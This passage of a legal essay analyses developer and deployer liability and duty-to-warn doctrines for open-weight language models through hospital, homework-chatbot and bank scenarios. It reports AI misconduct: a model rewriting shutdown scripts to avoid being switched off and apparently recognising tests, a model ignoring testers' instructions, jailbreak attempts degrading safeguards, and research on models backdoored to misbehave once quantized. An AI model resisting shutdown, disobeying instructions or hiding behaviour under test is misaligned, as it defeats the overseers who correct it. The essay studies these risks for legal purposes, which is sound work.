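The court in *Scott* also held that "speculation about a risk" does not give anyone constructive knowledge of it. Forum speculation that a new model might ignore instructions would therefore not establish what deployers should know, although it might give a particular reader a reason to test the model.

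### Looking for a common syllabus

General guidance is the most promising source of shared knowledge. The main candidates are NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, its companion profile for generative AI, the list of language-model risks published by the security organisation OWASP, and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that voluntary standards like NIST's framework already carry legal force through tort law, because American courts judge conduct by what was reasonable, not merely by what was common.

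The 1932 tugboat case cited for this view supports it only up to a point. A court could look in a published framework for precautions that most deployers neglect, but a voluntary standard is normally only evidence of reasonable care. A jury may decide that reasonable care required more than the standard, or less. The existence of a standard also doesn't prove that companies have read it.

Justice Richman's opinion in *Watts v. Abex* (2024) shows what stronger proof looks like. Steven Watts opened a car repair shop in California in 1983 and never had more than one or two employees at a time. He was later diagnosed with mesothelioma and sued a maker of brake linings. The manufacturer could point to several things that connected him to the knowledge it wanted the court to presume:

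- He had completed a two-year college programme in car repair.
- He had certified, when applying for his state licence, that he would comply with the applicable laws and regulations.
- He understood that federal and state workplace safety rules covered his shop.
- In 1977 the state health department had written to vehicle mechanics that brake linings contained asbestos, "a known cause of human cancer".

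Watts said he never looked at manufacturers' manuals because he already knew how to do brake jobs safely. The trial judge had refused to let the jury consider whether Watts was a sophisticated user. The appeal court called this an error and ordered a new trial, holding only that a jury could find that Watts should have known about the hazards.

A developer relying on a voluntary framework would need similar evidence, such as courses that teach it or employers who expect staff to know it. Sometimes the deployer's own statements will provide that evidence. A hospital that tells the public it follows NIST's framework has made much the same kind of representation as Johnson did with his certificate, and would struggle to deny knowing what the framework contains.

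*AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) finds little agreement on the content of the special duties that scholars want to impose on people who build AI. A review in Jotwell reports that Choi considers strict liability the appropriate standard for now because the field is so new. But engineers who disagree about their duties, such as how fair a hiring model has to be, can still both know that language models invent things. A small core of shared knowledge is therefore plausible, even without an agreed professional standard.

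The law firm Arnold & Porter suggests in *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026) that, in cases involving sophisticated users, AI companies may argue that their warnings were adequate as a matter of law or that the risk was obvious. When the firm published this in February, courts had not adopted any general theory of the duty AI companies owe.

### General hazards and hazards of one model

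The danger in Johnson's case came from R-22, which behaves the same way in every machine. If American Standard had built that particular unit with a faulty valve, his training for the certificate would not have covered the defect.

The hazards of models can be divided in the same way. Invented facts, malicious instructions hidden in input and safeguards lost in fine-tuning are hazards of language models generally, so deployers can learn about them from a guide or a course. Other hazards are specific to one model, and somebody has to test that model to find them. The bank cannot learn from a general guide that GLM-5.3 repeatedly used memorised code after testers had forbidden it, nor can the hospital learn from one that its model omits more symptoms in long interviews.

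A developer will want to describe the danger broadly, because deployers are more likely to know of a general danger than a specific one. A drill manufacturer tried this in *Buckner v Milwaukee* (California Court of Appeal, 2013). Kevin Buckner, a maintenance worker, badly injured his arm when the bit of a powerful drill jammed and the drill spun in his hands. The drill had originally come with a side handle for control, but his employer no longer had it. The manufacturer argued that maintenance workers know drills can jam and twist.

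The court held that this was not enough. A sophisticated user must know as much as the manufacturer does about the hazard, how serious the injury could be and how to reduce the risk. A jury had sided with the manufacturer, but the trial judge ordered a new trial on the failure-to-warn claims, and the court upheld that order. These three requirements give a mixed result for the hospital.

| What the user must know | Buckner | The hospital |
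|---|---|---|
| The hazard | He knew that drills can jam and twist. | It knows that models leave things out, but not how often this one does. |
| How serious the harm could be | He testified that he did not know a drill could injure him so badly. | Its clinicians know exactly what can happen when chest pain goes unrecorded. |
| How to reduce the risk | The trial judge found no evidence that he should have known the drill was unsafe without its side handle. | It knows that a nurse can check the summaries, but not that long interviews need checking most. |

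One might reply that the hospital can start from the general hazard and discover the specific one by testing. Whether this works depends on how rare the failure is. If the model omits a symptom in one interview in 1,000, and the hospital tries it on 40 intake forms, the chance of seeing even one omission is

1 − 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 4%

The hospital would need about 3,000 forms for a 95% chance of finding the failure, and someone would have to compare every summary with the original. If the model card gives a rate of one in 200 when patients report more than six symptoms, the hospital can test only those cases, and about 600 would be enough for the same chance. A common failure is much easier to find. If a trick gets the homework chatbot to write abuse half the time, ten attempts have a 99.9% chance of revealing it.

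A presumption based on trade should therefore cover general hazards and failures common enough for a short test to reveal, but not a rare failure of one model, which a deployer can realistically learn about only from someone who has tested that model at length. This division also suits the court's concern about excessive warnings, because a developer could mention the general hazards in one line with a link, for readers who belong to no trade, and use the rest of the model card for what it found in this model.

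### The hospital

Under the *Scott* case, a developer would have to show that doctors, nurses or hospital IT staff learn how language models fail, and a medical licence doesn't show that. A court should presume that the hospital knows models can invent or omit things, because that is now close to common knowledge. The court could also reasonably expect the IT department to know about hidden instructions if the developer or the patient proves that people in such jobs normally do.

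This presumption could matter in two lawsuits. If a patient sues the hospital, what similar hospitals know helps determine how careful the hospital should have been. If the hospital then tries to recover some of that money from the developer, the developer will argue that the hospital needed no warning. Even when that argument fails as a complete defence, it can affect how a jury divides the blame. The jury in *Scott* put 19% of the fault on the mechanic and 22% on Ford.

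The patient is in a different position because she is not a sophisticated user of language models. In *Stewart v. Union Carbide*, a 2010 decision quoted in the notes to California's jury instruction, the court refused to measure a supplier's duty to warn a worker by what the supplier's customers should have learned from public sources. The hospital's knowledge might still help the developer under the separate rules on relying on an intermediary to give a warning.

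The defence also varies by state and by type of claim. Federal courts applying Michigan and New Jersey law have allowed it in negligence but not in strict liability, while California allows it in both. The state could also matter if the hospital complained that the developer left out a checking tool, rather than that its card was inadequate. Indiana's highest court has extended the defence to claims that a product lacked safety features (Indiana Courts, 2019), but a California court refused in 2009 to apply it to a claim about the design of a refrigerant, reasoning that the defence concerns warnings.

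### The three-person firm

The homework firm will want the court to compare it only with other tiny businesses. Watts's lawyers argued similarly that his peers were owners and operators of small repair shops, and Richman found no authority for excusing such a group from the safety rules. So being small is a poor excuse by itself. But the court relied on Watts's training, his licence and the regulations that bound his shop, and the firm's founders may have no comparable training, licence or regulations.

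They might compare themselves instead with the plaintiff in *Moran v. Foster Wheeler* (2016), who sold asbestos insulation. No evidence in that case showed how the scientific and industrial knowledge about asbestos could be attributed to salespeople. The comparison is weak because the firm does more than resell a model. It chose the model, wrote its instructions and designed a product for children.

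Courts look at what people do as well as what they call themselves. In *Bjoin v. J-M Manufacturing Company, Inc* (FindLaw, 2025), a man with lung cancer said he had been just a labourer laying pipe in 1983 and 1984, but there was evidence that he had supervised work and dealt with customers. The court let stand the jury's finding that he was a sophisticated user, largely because his appeal had ignored that evidence. The case therefore doesn't settle what an ordinary labourer should know.

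It seems fair to presume the firm knows that its chatbot will sometimes teach wrong answers, that some pupils will try to make it misbehave, and that a modified model may refuse fewer requests than the original. The last presumption is the most debatable, since the firm did not do the fine-tuning. But the host's page links to the original model, and a company selling a modified version to 11-year-olds should at least wonder what the modification changed.

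### People with no trade at all

People who belong to no relevant trade also deploy open-weight models. A retired teacher, for example, might download a small model and set up a free online advice service for local parents. She would have no licence, no colleagues in the field and no training in software. It seems artificial to presume that she knows what "deployers" know just because she downloaded a model.

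The usual reply is that anyone who takes on skilled work must do it with reasonable skill. A New Mexico jury instruction, *13-830. Implied warranty to use reasonable skill* (1991, NMOneSource), applies this to anyone who undertakes "a kind of work which requires some learning", whether or not it is an established trade. The instruction concerns contracts for services, so it wouldn't directly cover free advice. Section 299A of the Restatement (Second) sets a similar standard in negligence for people who provide services in a profession or trade.

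Justice Ternus's opinion in *Hartig v. Francois* (1997) shows how far this presumption extends. Curt Francois, who built retaining walls on the side, agreed to build one on an Iowa bluff. Parts of the wall reached eleven feet, but the stone he chose was safe only up to four, and portions collapsed. The trial court held him liable because he lacked the expertise for the wall he had agreed to build. His father had stepped in when Curt's back gave out, and spent about 34 hours mixing mortar and hauling and laying stone. The Iowa Supreme Court judged the father as a labourer and cleared him, because he had neither chosen the stone nor claimed to know about wall design.

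The retired teacher is more like the son, since she chose the model and offered the service. A friend who only helps parents log in is more like the father.

The reply is weaker when nobody has settled what the skill includes. Section 299A requires the knowledge "normally possessed" by members of the trade in good standing. If people who run small advice services don't normally know that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, the section gives a court no basis for presuming that the teacher knows it. The court would have to rely on the tugboat case and find that the whole group has been too slow to learn this.

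The section also lets people state that they have less skill than usual. The teacher could tell parents that she is an amateur and has not tested the model, and this notice might lower the standard of care they can hold her to. It should not lower the standard she owes a child from another family if one of her users harms that child with the model's help, because the child's parents never saw the notice or agreed to the risk.

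## When a developer may leave the warning to the deployer

The hospital's patient is not a sophisticated user of language models, and she will never see the model card. If the developer owes her a warning about missing symptoms, it has no practical way to deliver one, so it will want to argue that it warned the hospital and that warning her was the hospital's job. American courts accept versions of this argument for prescription medicines, for goods sold to knowledgeable businesses and for component parts. Each version has its own conditions, and most of them are hard to meet for a model that anyone can download. The conditions matter to deployers because the duty to warn often passes to them when the developer is excused from it.

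### Why drug companies warn doctors

Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug must warn the prescribing doctor but generally has no duty to warn the patient. Washington State's highest court said in 2022 that every American state has adopted the doctrine "in some iteration". The law firm Reed Smith, whose bloggers write for defence lawyers and openly favour the rule, quotes the ruling in a state-by-state survey.

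Justice Groban (2024), in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*, a decision of the California Supreme Court, explained the reasons for the doctrine. They come down to five assumptions about the person in the middle:

- The doctor has the training to understand the warning, which patients usually lack.
- The doctor knows the particular patient's needs and risk factors.
- The doctor decides independently whether to recommend the drug.
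- The manufacturer has given the doctor an adequate warning.
- The doctor can explain the risk to the patient better than the manufacturer could.

If the manufacturer properly warned the doctor but the doctor didn't pass the warning on, the patient has a claim against the doctor but not against the manufacturer. If the manufacturer's warning was inadequate, the patient can sue the manufacturer for failing to warn the doctor. Groban rejected the argument that the manufacturer then also had a duty to warn the patient directly.

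The American Law Institute's version is section 6(d) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, which Justice O'Hern quoted in the New Jersey case *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories Inc.* (1999). Under it, a manufacturer must give reasonable warnings to the doctors and other clinicians who can use them to reduce the risk of harm. If it knows, or has reason to know, that those clinicians won't be able to, it must warn the patient instead.

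### When nobody weighs the risk

Mass vaccination is the standard exception. In 1968, a federal appeals court held that a polio vaccine's manufacturer had to warn the people receiving it, because the clinic had no doctor present to weigh the risks and benefits for each of them. A New York court later took the same view of travel vaccines, where the manufacturer knew that people ordinarily got the injection without meaningful weighing of the risks. But New Jersey kept the ordinary doctrine for a childhood vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. All three cases involved vaccines, so the kind of product can't explain the difference.

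This exception fits many AI deployments. The hospital's chatbot talks to 50,000 patients a year before a clinician sees them, much as a vaccination clinic treats a line of people without assessing each one individually. A developer that promotes its model for unattended patient intake has reason to know that no expert will assess each conversation.

The second exception concerns advertising. Norplant was a contraceptive made up of six capsules that a doctor placed under the skin of the upper arm. According to the women who sued, its manufacturer began a large campaign in 1991 on television and in magazines such as *Glamour*, praising the product's convenience without mentioning pain or scarring when a doctor removed the capsules. The lower courts applied the learned intermediary doctrine anyway. O'Hern thought the law relied on "images of health care that no longer exist". He held that a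 manufacturer that makes claims directly to consumers should not be "unqualifiedly relieved" of the duty to warn them.

Few other states have adopted the advertising exception, and it would rarely help the users of an open-weight model, who usually don't know which model they are talking to. It might help the hospital's patient if the developer had promoted its model to the public as a reliable way to report symptoms.

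Reed Smith lists several states whose courts have also applied the doctrine to excuse pharmacists from warning customers about a prescribed drug's side effects. Hosts have a weaker claim to this protection. A host could say that it too merely hands over what somebody else chose, but those courts relied on a doctor having already made the medical decision, and nobody with comparable expertise chose the modified model for the homework firm.

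### Would the patient have acted differently?

After at least nine drugs failed to relieve Michelle Himes's severe depression, her doctor gave her electroconvulsive therapy 26 times. She says that the only risk she heard about was short-term memory loss, and that the treatment caused permanent brain damage and severe amnesia. She sued the device's maker for failing to warn her doctor. The doctor testified that he would have recommended the treatment even after a stronger warning, and the company argued that her claim therefore failed.

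Groban disagreed. A patient can prove causation by showing that the doctor would have passed on the stronger warning and a prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment despite the doctor's advice. The test is objective because a patient who has been hurt will naturally believe she would have refused. Groban accepted that prudent patients might rarely refuse a last-resort treatment. The decision has worried defence lawyers, and Boranian complains that claimants are already trying to extend it.

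Suppose a court applied this test to the hospital. With one omission in 1,000 interviews and one injury in 100 omissions, the patient's risk of injury is one in 100,000. If she has more than six symptoms, the omission rate in the invented model card rises to one in 200 and her risk to one in 20,000. A prudent patient might accept either risk if the chatbot got her seen sooner, so she would have trouble proving that a warning would have made her refuse the chatbot. Her better argument is that a warning would have led her to tell the nurse about the chest pain herself, which takes ten seconds. Groban answered only the question a federal appeals court had put to him, so *Himes* does not settle whether she could prove causation this way.

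The company's lawyer asserted at oral argument that the doctor had never read any of the material the company sent him, and that this broke the causal chain. Groban also declined to decide whether it would, or how a doctor's carelessness in reading warnings might affect the analysis. These questions could decide many cases about model cards, because the developer could make the same argument about a card that nobody at the hospital opened.

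### Businesses that know what they are buying

For most other goods, the rule comes from comment n to section 388 of the Restatement (Second). Warning the direct buyer is sometimes enough, but only if the supplier can be reasonably confident that the warning will reach the people who need it to stay safe. Courts call this the sophisticated intermediary rule, the sophisticated purchaser rule or, confusingly, the learned intermediary rule.

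The leading California case is *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016), decided by the state's Supreme Court. In the 1970s Special Electric arranged sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to Johns-Manville, the oldest and largest American maker of asbestos products. Traces of crocidolite ended up in cement pipe because Johns-Manville recycled broken scraps. William Webb handled the pipe between 1969 and 1979 as a warehouseman and driver, and nobody told him that the dust could cause cancer. In 2011 he learned that he had mesothelioma. A jury put 49% of the fault on Johns-Manville, 18% on Special Electric and the rest on others. The trial judge entered judgment for Special Electric despite the verdict.

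The California Supreme Court agreed that the verdict against Special Electric should stand. A supplier that wants to use this defence has to prove two things:

1. It gave the buyer an adequate warning, or knew that the buyer was aware, or should have been aware, of the specific danger.
2. It actually relied on the buyer to warn the people who would encounter the product, and this reliance was reasonable.

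Johns-Manville knew a great deal about asbestos. But there was no evidence that it knew how much more dangerous crocidolite was than other types, and at least one Special Electric salesperson had told customers that crocidolite was safer. The hospital similarly knows that chatbots leave things out, but not that this one leaves out more when patients list many symptoms.

The second requirement makes the rule stricter than the one for drug companies, which don't have to show that they relied on a particular doctor to warn the patient. Special Electric had no evidence that it relied on Johns-Manville to give warnings. Such reliance might not have been reasonable anyway, because a former Johns-Manville employee testified that the company had not warned its own workers before the mid-1970s.

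Whether a supplier can reasonably rely on a buyer to warn users depends mainly on how grave the danger is, how likely the buyer is to pass the warning on, and whether the supplier could have warned users directly. A maker of ski bindings met this standard in a 1990 California case, *Persons v. Salomon*. It had told a rental shop that the bindings did not work safely with certain untreated boots, and had explained how to recognise and treat those boots. It had no effective way to reach skiers, and the shop had its own legal duty to look after them.

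Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye, dissenting on this point in *Webb*, would not have let a supplier skip the warning merely because the buyer should already have known of the hazard. She argued that warning a direct buyer takes little effort, and that if every seller may assume the next one knows, no one down the chain has to be told. Her objection is even stronger for open-weight models, because the chain is often longer and its members may be strangers. A developer could assume that modifiers understand the hazard, a modifier could assume that the host's customers do, and the three people selling homework help would learn nothing.

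### Relying on a stranger

Special Electric knew its customer, Johns-Manville, whose scientists sometimes met with Special Electric and other vendors to discuss research. The California Supreme Court said a jury could infer actual reliance from circumstantial evidence about the parties' dealings. But a developer has no dealings with an anonymous downloader. It can't consider the downloader's reputation for care or ask how the downloader warns its users, because it doesn't know the downloader exists.

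The developer still has some decent arguments for relying on the deployer. Comment n allows people to rely to some extent on others doing their duty, since modern life would otherwise be intolerable, and a deployer owes a duty of care to its own users. The developer has no means of reaching those users. California courts once excused suppliers largely for that reason, including a company whose acid another business used in drain cleaner and one whose chemical another business repackaged as lighter fluid. But the court in *Webb* treated the difficulty of reaching users as one factor among several.

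The arguments for leaving the warning to the deployer get weaker as the danger grows. A supplier of something extremely dangerous may have to take further steps, such as asking about the buyer's warning practices. It also can't ignore known facts that suggest the warning won't be passed on. Use restrictions often get lost when people upload modified versions of a model, and a developer that knows this has reason to suspect that safety warnings get lost the same way.

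The anonymity is also partly the developer's choice. A company that ships chemicals in tank trucks cannot put a label where the final customer will see it, but a model developer can ask people for their names, email addresses and intended uses before they download the weights. Hugging Face already lets developers require this. Registration would not identify people who get copies elsewhere, and it would put off some of the researchers who benefit most from open release. But it would give the developer a list of direct recipients and some evidence that it had relied on them to pass on the warning.

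A developer can also make the warning harder to separate from the model by putting the main limits in a configuration file, or by supplying software that displays them when an engineer first starts the model. A modifier could delete the warning, but would then have trouble explaining the deletion to a jury.

It seems reasonable for a developer to leave warnings about ordinary failures to unknown downloaders if it described those failures specifically and sent the description with the weights. This is much harder to defend if the failure could kill someone in a use the developer promotes. A developer that recommends its model for patient intake should at least find out who is using it that way.

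### Whether posting a card counts as telling anyone

*Webb* requires an adequate warning to the product's "immediate purchaser", so it is unclear whether a developer warns anyone by posting a model card on a public page. Reed Smith cites a 2013 federal appeals decision, applying Florida law, under which vaccine makers warn doctors through an insert that comes with each vial. A model card that arrives in the same folder as the weights is quite similar to that insert. The hospital downloaded its copy from the developer's own page, so a court could fairly treat it as warned of any hazard the card describes clearly, even if nobody opened the file.

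The homework firm had access to a modified model through a host's page that links to the original, but it never received a folder. The developer delivered nothing to the firm, and the modifier could have copied the original warnings but did not.

A court might still find that a careful company selling to 11-year-olds would have clicked the link. The company would then have constructive knowledge of the original card, but that would not prove that the developer had warned the company or reasonably relied on it to warn users. The court could therefore hold the company responsible for not reading the card and still not excuse the developer.

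If the bank learns from an outside report, such as Irregular's tests, that GLM-5.3 ignores instructions, the bank has notice, but Z.AI still has not warned it. To use the bank's knowledge in its defence under *Webb*, Z.AI would have to prove that it knew the bank was aware of the problem or should have been. Z.AI would also need to have relied on the bank to protect other people.

### Parts and the products people build from them

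A developer may prefer to call its model a component. Under section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a component supplier is liable for harm from the finished product if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier substantially participated in building it into the product and the combination made the product defective. The supplier generally has no duty to warn a sophisticated buyer that the component is unsuited to the special use the buyer makes of it.

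Courts apply a similar rule to raw materials. In *Artiglio v. General Electric* (1998), a California court held that a supplier of silicone compounds did not have to warn people who received breast implants, even though it knew how its customer was using the material. The compounds were not inherently dangerous, the supplier had sold them in bulk to a sophisticated manufacturer that substantially changed them, and the supplier had played little part in making the implants.

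A general-purpose model resembles such a material because its developer can't study every application people might build. If the hospital turned a model meant for casual conversation into a triage tool, the developer could argue that it had no duty to warn about that special use. But the hospital might not count as a sophisticated buyer, and if the model drops items from any long list, the fault may lie in the component itself. The argument would be weaker still if the model card recommended the model for summarising medical interviews.

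The U.S. Supreme Court's *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019) dealt with a product that needed somebody else's dangerous part. Manufacturers had sold pumps, blowers and turbines to the Navy, often without the asbestos insulation or parts that the machines needed to work as intended. The Navy added the asbestos later, and two veterans who had served on the ships developed cancer. By six votes to three, the justices held that a manufacturer must warn when

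- its product requires the added part,
- it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and
- it has no reason to believe that users will realise the danger.

The majority rejected a broader rule requiring manufacturers to warn about every part that somebody might foreseeably add, and it confined its own rule to maritime cases. Faegre Drinker's *A Component Part Supplier's Duty to Warn* contrasts the majority's rule with section 5, under which a supplier generally has to warn only about the risks of its own product. Justice Gorsuch, in dissent, asked whether someone selling hot dog buns would now have to warn about processed meat, and when a part is "required" rather than preferred.

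The shipyard rule might also apply to agent software. Suppose a company sells the bank a coding harness that does nothing until the bank loads a model into it. The harness requires a model much as a turbine required insulation, so a court borrowing the rule could make the seller warn about dangers it knows the combination creates. A developer that directs users to connect its model to such a harness might have a similar duty. But the majority also thought that the maker of a complete product will often understand the combined danger better than a parts maker. At the bank, the people who chose the model, the harness and the agent's permissions probably understand the combination best.

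### Google and the model behind Character.AI

A federal court in Florida has considered a claim against an alleged supplier of an underlying model. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had talked for months with chatbots on the Character.AI app, died by suicide. Google, the alleged supplier, replied that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (M.D. Fla. 2025), a federal judge allowed Garcia to proceed on the theory that Google had made a component of Character Technologies' app. Garcia alleged that the company's founders had invented the underlying model and first built it while working at Google, and that Google had contributed intellectual property, AI technology, and computing services without which the app would not have been a product. The judge had to assume that these allegations were true,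 so the order established only that Garcia could try to prove them.

One passage in the order may help open-weight developers. The judge wrote that if Garcia meant only that the app used "similar technology" that Google had made public, she had not alleged that Google supplied a component. The judge relied on an earlier case in which a brand-name drug company did not become a supplier of generic drugs just because their makers had copied its label. A developer could argue that it too merely made something public. But the hospital runs the very weights that the developer trained, so they are more like a supplied component than a copied label.

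The developer has a stronger argument about participation. Google's alleged help included services tailored to Character Technologies, and the companies had unusually close ties. According to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, Google later licensed the technology and hired key engineers. A developer that publishes weights and never hears from the hospital has not participated in building the intake system, though it might have if it sent engineers to help install it. This could discourage developers from helping deployers use their models safely, because doing so could expose them to more liability for what the deployers build.

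### The assumptions applied to the three deployers

The five assumptions behind the drug rule are also a useful test of whether a deployer can do an intermediary's job.

| Assumption | Hospital | Homework firm | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can understand the warning. | Clinicians understand the injury, but nobody there has trained a language model. | Probably not, if the warning is technical. | Its security staff probably can. |
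| It knows the person at risk. | The chatbot questions patients before a clinician sees them. | It may know little beyond a pupil's age. | It knows its account holders, but this barely affects the risk. |
| It judges each case independently. | Only if a nurse checks more than the summary. | No, because the chatbot answers alone. | Only if a programmer approves the agent's commands. |
| It has received an adequate warning. | Yes, if the card describes the omissions. | No. It has four lines and a link. | Z.AI warned about hacking ability, but not about ignored instructions. |
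| It is better placed to warn than the developer. | Yes. | Yes. | Yes, though a warning would be little use to account holders. |

All three deployers are better placed to warn than the developer, but that alone would make none of them a learned intermediary. The hospital seems the strongest candidate because it employs doctors, but no doctor prescribes the chatbot. The triage nurse can't apply her expertise to chest pain that the summary leaves out. She would be a much better intermediary if she could see the patient's original answers or asked about the main symptoms herself.

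Even a doctor who reviews every case may be unable to assess the software. In *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2017), Nicholson Price, a law professor who studies medical AI, asked whether the learned intermediary doctrine should give way when doctors can't fully understand the technologies they use. A doctor who can't evaluate a warning can only pass it on, so leaving the decision to him would excuse the manufacturer without giving the patient expert judgment.

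One answer is that doctors routinely prescribe drugs whose workings nobody fully understands. They can do so sensibly because trials measure how often a drug causes harm, and in which patients. By that standard, the hospital doesn't need to understand the model's weights, but it does need test results that relate to its own patients. A clinician can act on a failure rate for long interviews, but not on a vague disclaimer. So the objection is strongest where the developer has no useful failure rates to share, and then the developer shouldn't be able to pass its duty to the hospital.

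The homework firm also has a commercial reason not to pass on the warning. Comment n recognises that a business may hold back a warning that makes its product less attractive, and parents may not want to buy a chatbot that could help their child bully a classmate. Parents fit two of the assumptions better than the firm does, since they know the child and can decide whether to allow the chatbot. Garcia's failure-to-warn claim survived partly because she alleged that she would have stopped her son from using the app if she had known its dangers. The firm should therefore warn parents in words they can use. It still needs filters, because a warning to one family does not protect the classmate.

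The bank is barely an intermediary, because its own programmers use the model and account holders could do nothing with a notice that a coding agent might delete a payments table. A developer being sued would do better to argue that the bank was a sophisticated user that already knew the danger. Whoever wins that argument, the bank has to protect account holders by limiting what the agent can do.

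### If the developer is excused

Suppose a court decides that the hospital's model card was specific and came with the weights, and that the developer reasonably left any further warning to the hospital. The developer would have a defence to the patient's claim that it failed to warn her, though she could still challenge the model's design. The same facts would make it very hard for the hospital to claim that it didn't know about the omissions. A doctor who receives a drug warning must tell the patient whatever she needs to make an informed choice, and by analogy the hospital may have to warn its patients about the chatbot.

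The warning to patients need not repeat the model card. A patient would find "Tell the nurse your most worrying symptom, even if you have typed it here" more useful than a table of omission rates. The nurse would still need to check long interviews, because some patients are too ill or confused to follow the advice.

If the court doesn't excuse the developer, the hospital may also be liable. If a $500,000 award were divided as in *Webb*, the asbestos buyer's share would be $245,000, the supplier's $90,000 and the others' $165,000. Excusing the supplier would remove one possible source of compensation for the victim, and state law would determine whether the others had to make up the difference.

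This matters most when the deployer has no money. In *DeVries*, the asbestos makers had gone bankrupt and the veterans' families apparently believed the Navy was immune, so they sued the companies that made the pumps and turbines. Gorsuch suspected the shortage of solvent defendants had influenced the majority. A rule that readily leaves warnings to deployers would create the same difficulty for someone injured through the homework firm's chatbot, because a business with three staff may be unable to pay a large award.

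A deployer can also become a supplier. If the homework firm licenses its chatbot to a school, the firm must decide whether it can leave warnings to the teachers. It would have a better case for this than the original developer had for leaving warnings to the firm, because it knows who its customer is, can explain the hazards before signing a contract, and can ask what the teachers plan to tell pupils and parents.

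## When the deployed model is not the model that was tested

A model card can be specific and come with the weights but still describe a different system from the one that causes harm. The developer may have tested the model with filters it did not release. Someone may since have compressed or fine-tuned the weights, or uploaded them under a new name without mentioning the original. Each of these weakens the case that the deployer should have known what others had published about the model's hazards.

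### Filters that stay on the developer's servers

A hospital that downloads the weights gets none of the filters on the developer's own service, so it has to supply its own.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) measures how much the filters affect one model. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the study, but Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, agreed its fee in advance and did not let DeepSeek revise the findings. Concordia AI tested the model with and without filters, covering help with cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, and loss of control, which includes resisting shutdown.

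The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases without filters, and in 12% with them. A bank that ran its own copy without the filters and relied on the 12% figure would underestimate the rate by a factor of more than three.

Neither figure predicts how often this would happen at a bank. The percentages cover only cases where the question of shutdown arose, which may be rare in ordinary coding. Concordia AI advises caution in interpreting the results because the model often seemed to recognise the shutdown test as a test. A model that detects a test might behave better than usual, or might treat the scenario as a game. Concordia AI also reached the model through an online interface, so its results without filters only approximate what a downloaded copy would do with a bank's own software and settings.

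The filters also helped when testers tried to get around the model's safeguards and adapted their attempts. These attempts lowered the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Filters improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain for biological risks.

With filters on, the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. A hospital choosing a model to run itself can't rely on that comparison, because it won't have the filters. Concordia AI also found that the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the strongest open and closed models in all five areas, but that shouldn't reassure the hospital much, because a less capable model with weak safeguards may still be riskier to deploy.

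A deployer that runs its own copy should know, without reading any of this research, that the developer's filters are missing, because it installed the system itself. It can't be expected to know the size of the effect without reading the published results. Concordia AI published its summary in late November, and by 30 November *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), an article in the French trade publication Le Monde Informatique, was presenting the results as a concern for companies that host their own models. A company running this model should therefore learn of the figures at its next regular check for new reports.

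### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December

About a week after Concordia AI's report, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it manages serious risks from its models. The company treats open release and its own online service as two channels. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai reports that DeepSeek will assess the risks of each channel separately (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) adds that the channels need separate approvals, so approval for the online service does not cover release for download.

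DeepSeek will test every model it plans to release openly without those filters, according to 刘. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek then grades the model in each area by comparing it with other companies' models.

| Grade | How the model compares in that area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
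| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Further risk analysis, strict safeguards, a test without filters and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with the leading closed models or above them | As for L2, plus a documented margin of safety below DeepSeek's limits |

DeepSeek says that for L2 models it will prefer safeguards that still work after release, and will consider releasing the models in stages. The committee has at least seven members from management and teams such as safety, legal and product.

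The most useful part of DeepSeek's policy for deployers is what it promises to include in model cards, and *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest account of this. Each card will describe the model's intended uses and known limitations and confirm that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy. It will also name the risks covered, summarise the results, including any from outside testers, and give the reasons for release. One stated purpose is to give deployers the information they need to use the model safely in their own setting.

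If DeepSeek keeps these promises, its deployers will find it harder to plead ignorance. A hospital that downloads the weights would have test results for roughly the system it will run, in a document written partly for deployers. The promises also help DeepSeek a little under *Webb*, the California asbestos case, because they are some evidence that DeepSeek actually relies on deployers to act on its warnings.

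But DeepSeek set the policy itself, and 刘 doubts whether companies will enforce such commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek has not committed to publishing its full analysis of safety margins for the most capable models. The four risk areas also leave out most everyday accidents. If a model omits chest pain from a summary, the error is neither a cyberattack nor a loss of control, so the hospital would have to hope that DeepSeek had listed it under "known limitations". DeepSeek also can't test the changes other people make to the weights after release.

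### Compressed copies

GLM-5.3's weights would take up about 1,500 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 375 gigabytes at 4 bits, but every weight in the smaller copy is rounded.

In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models* (2025), Kharinaev and colleagues compared four language models with 66 versions compressed by rounding (quantization). They used four safety benchmarks, one of which had 1,067 difficult questions, with people judging some of the answers. Compression could make the models less safe, and no method was consistently the best across models, benchmarks and levels of compression. A deployer therefore can't assume from a method's reputation that its own compressed model is safe.

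The largest published gaps come from deliberate sabotage. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Egashira and colleagues built models that behaved normally at full precision but badly once compressed in a popular format. In one experiment, compression raised the rate of insecure code by 88.7 percentage points. Accidental damage is unlikely to be nearly this bad, but the experiment shows that a clean result for the full model does not guarantee one for the compressed model.

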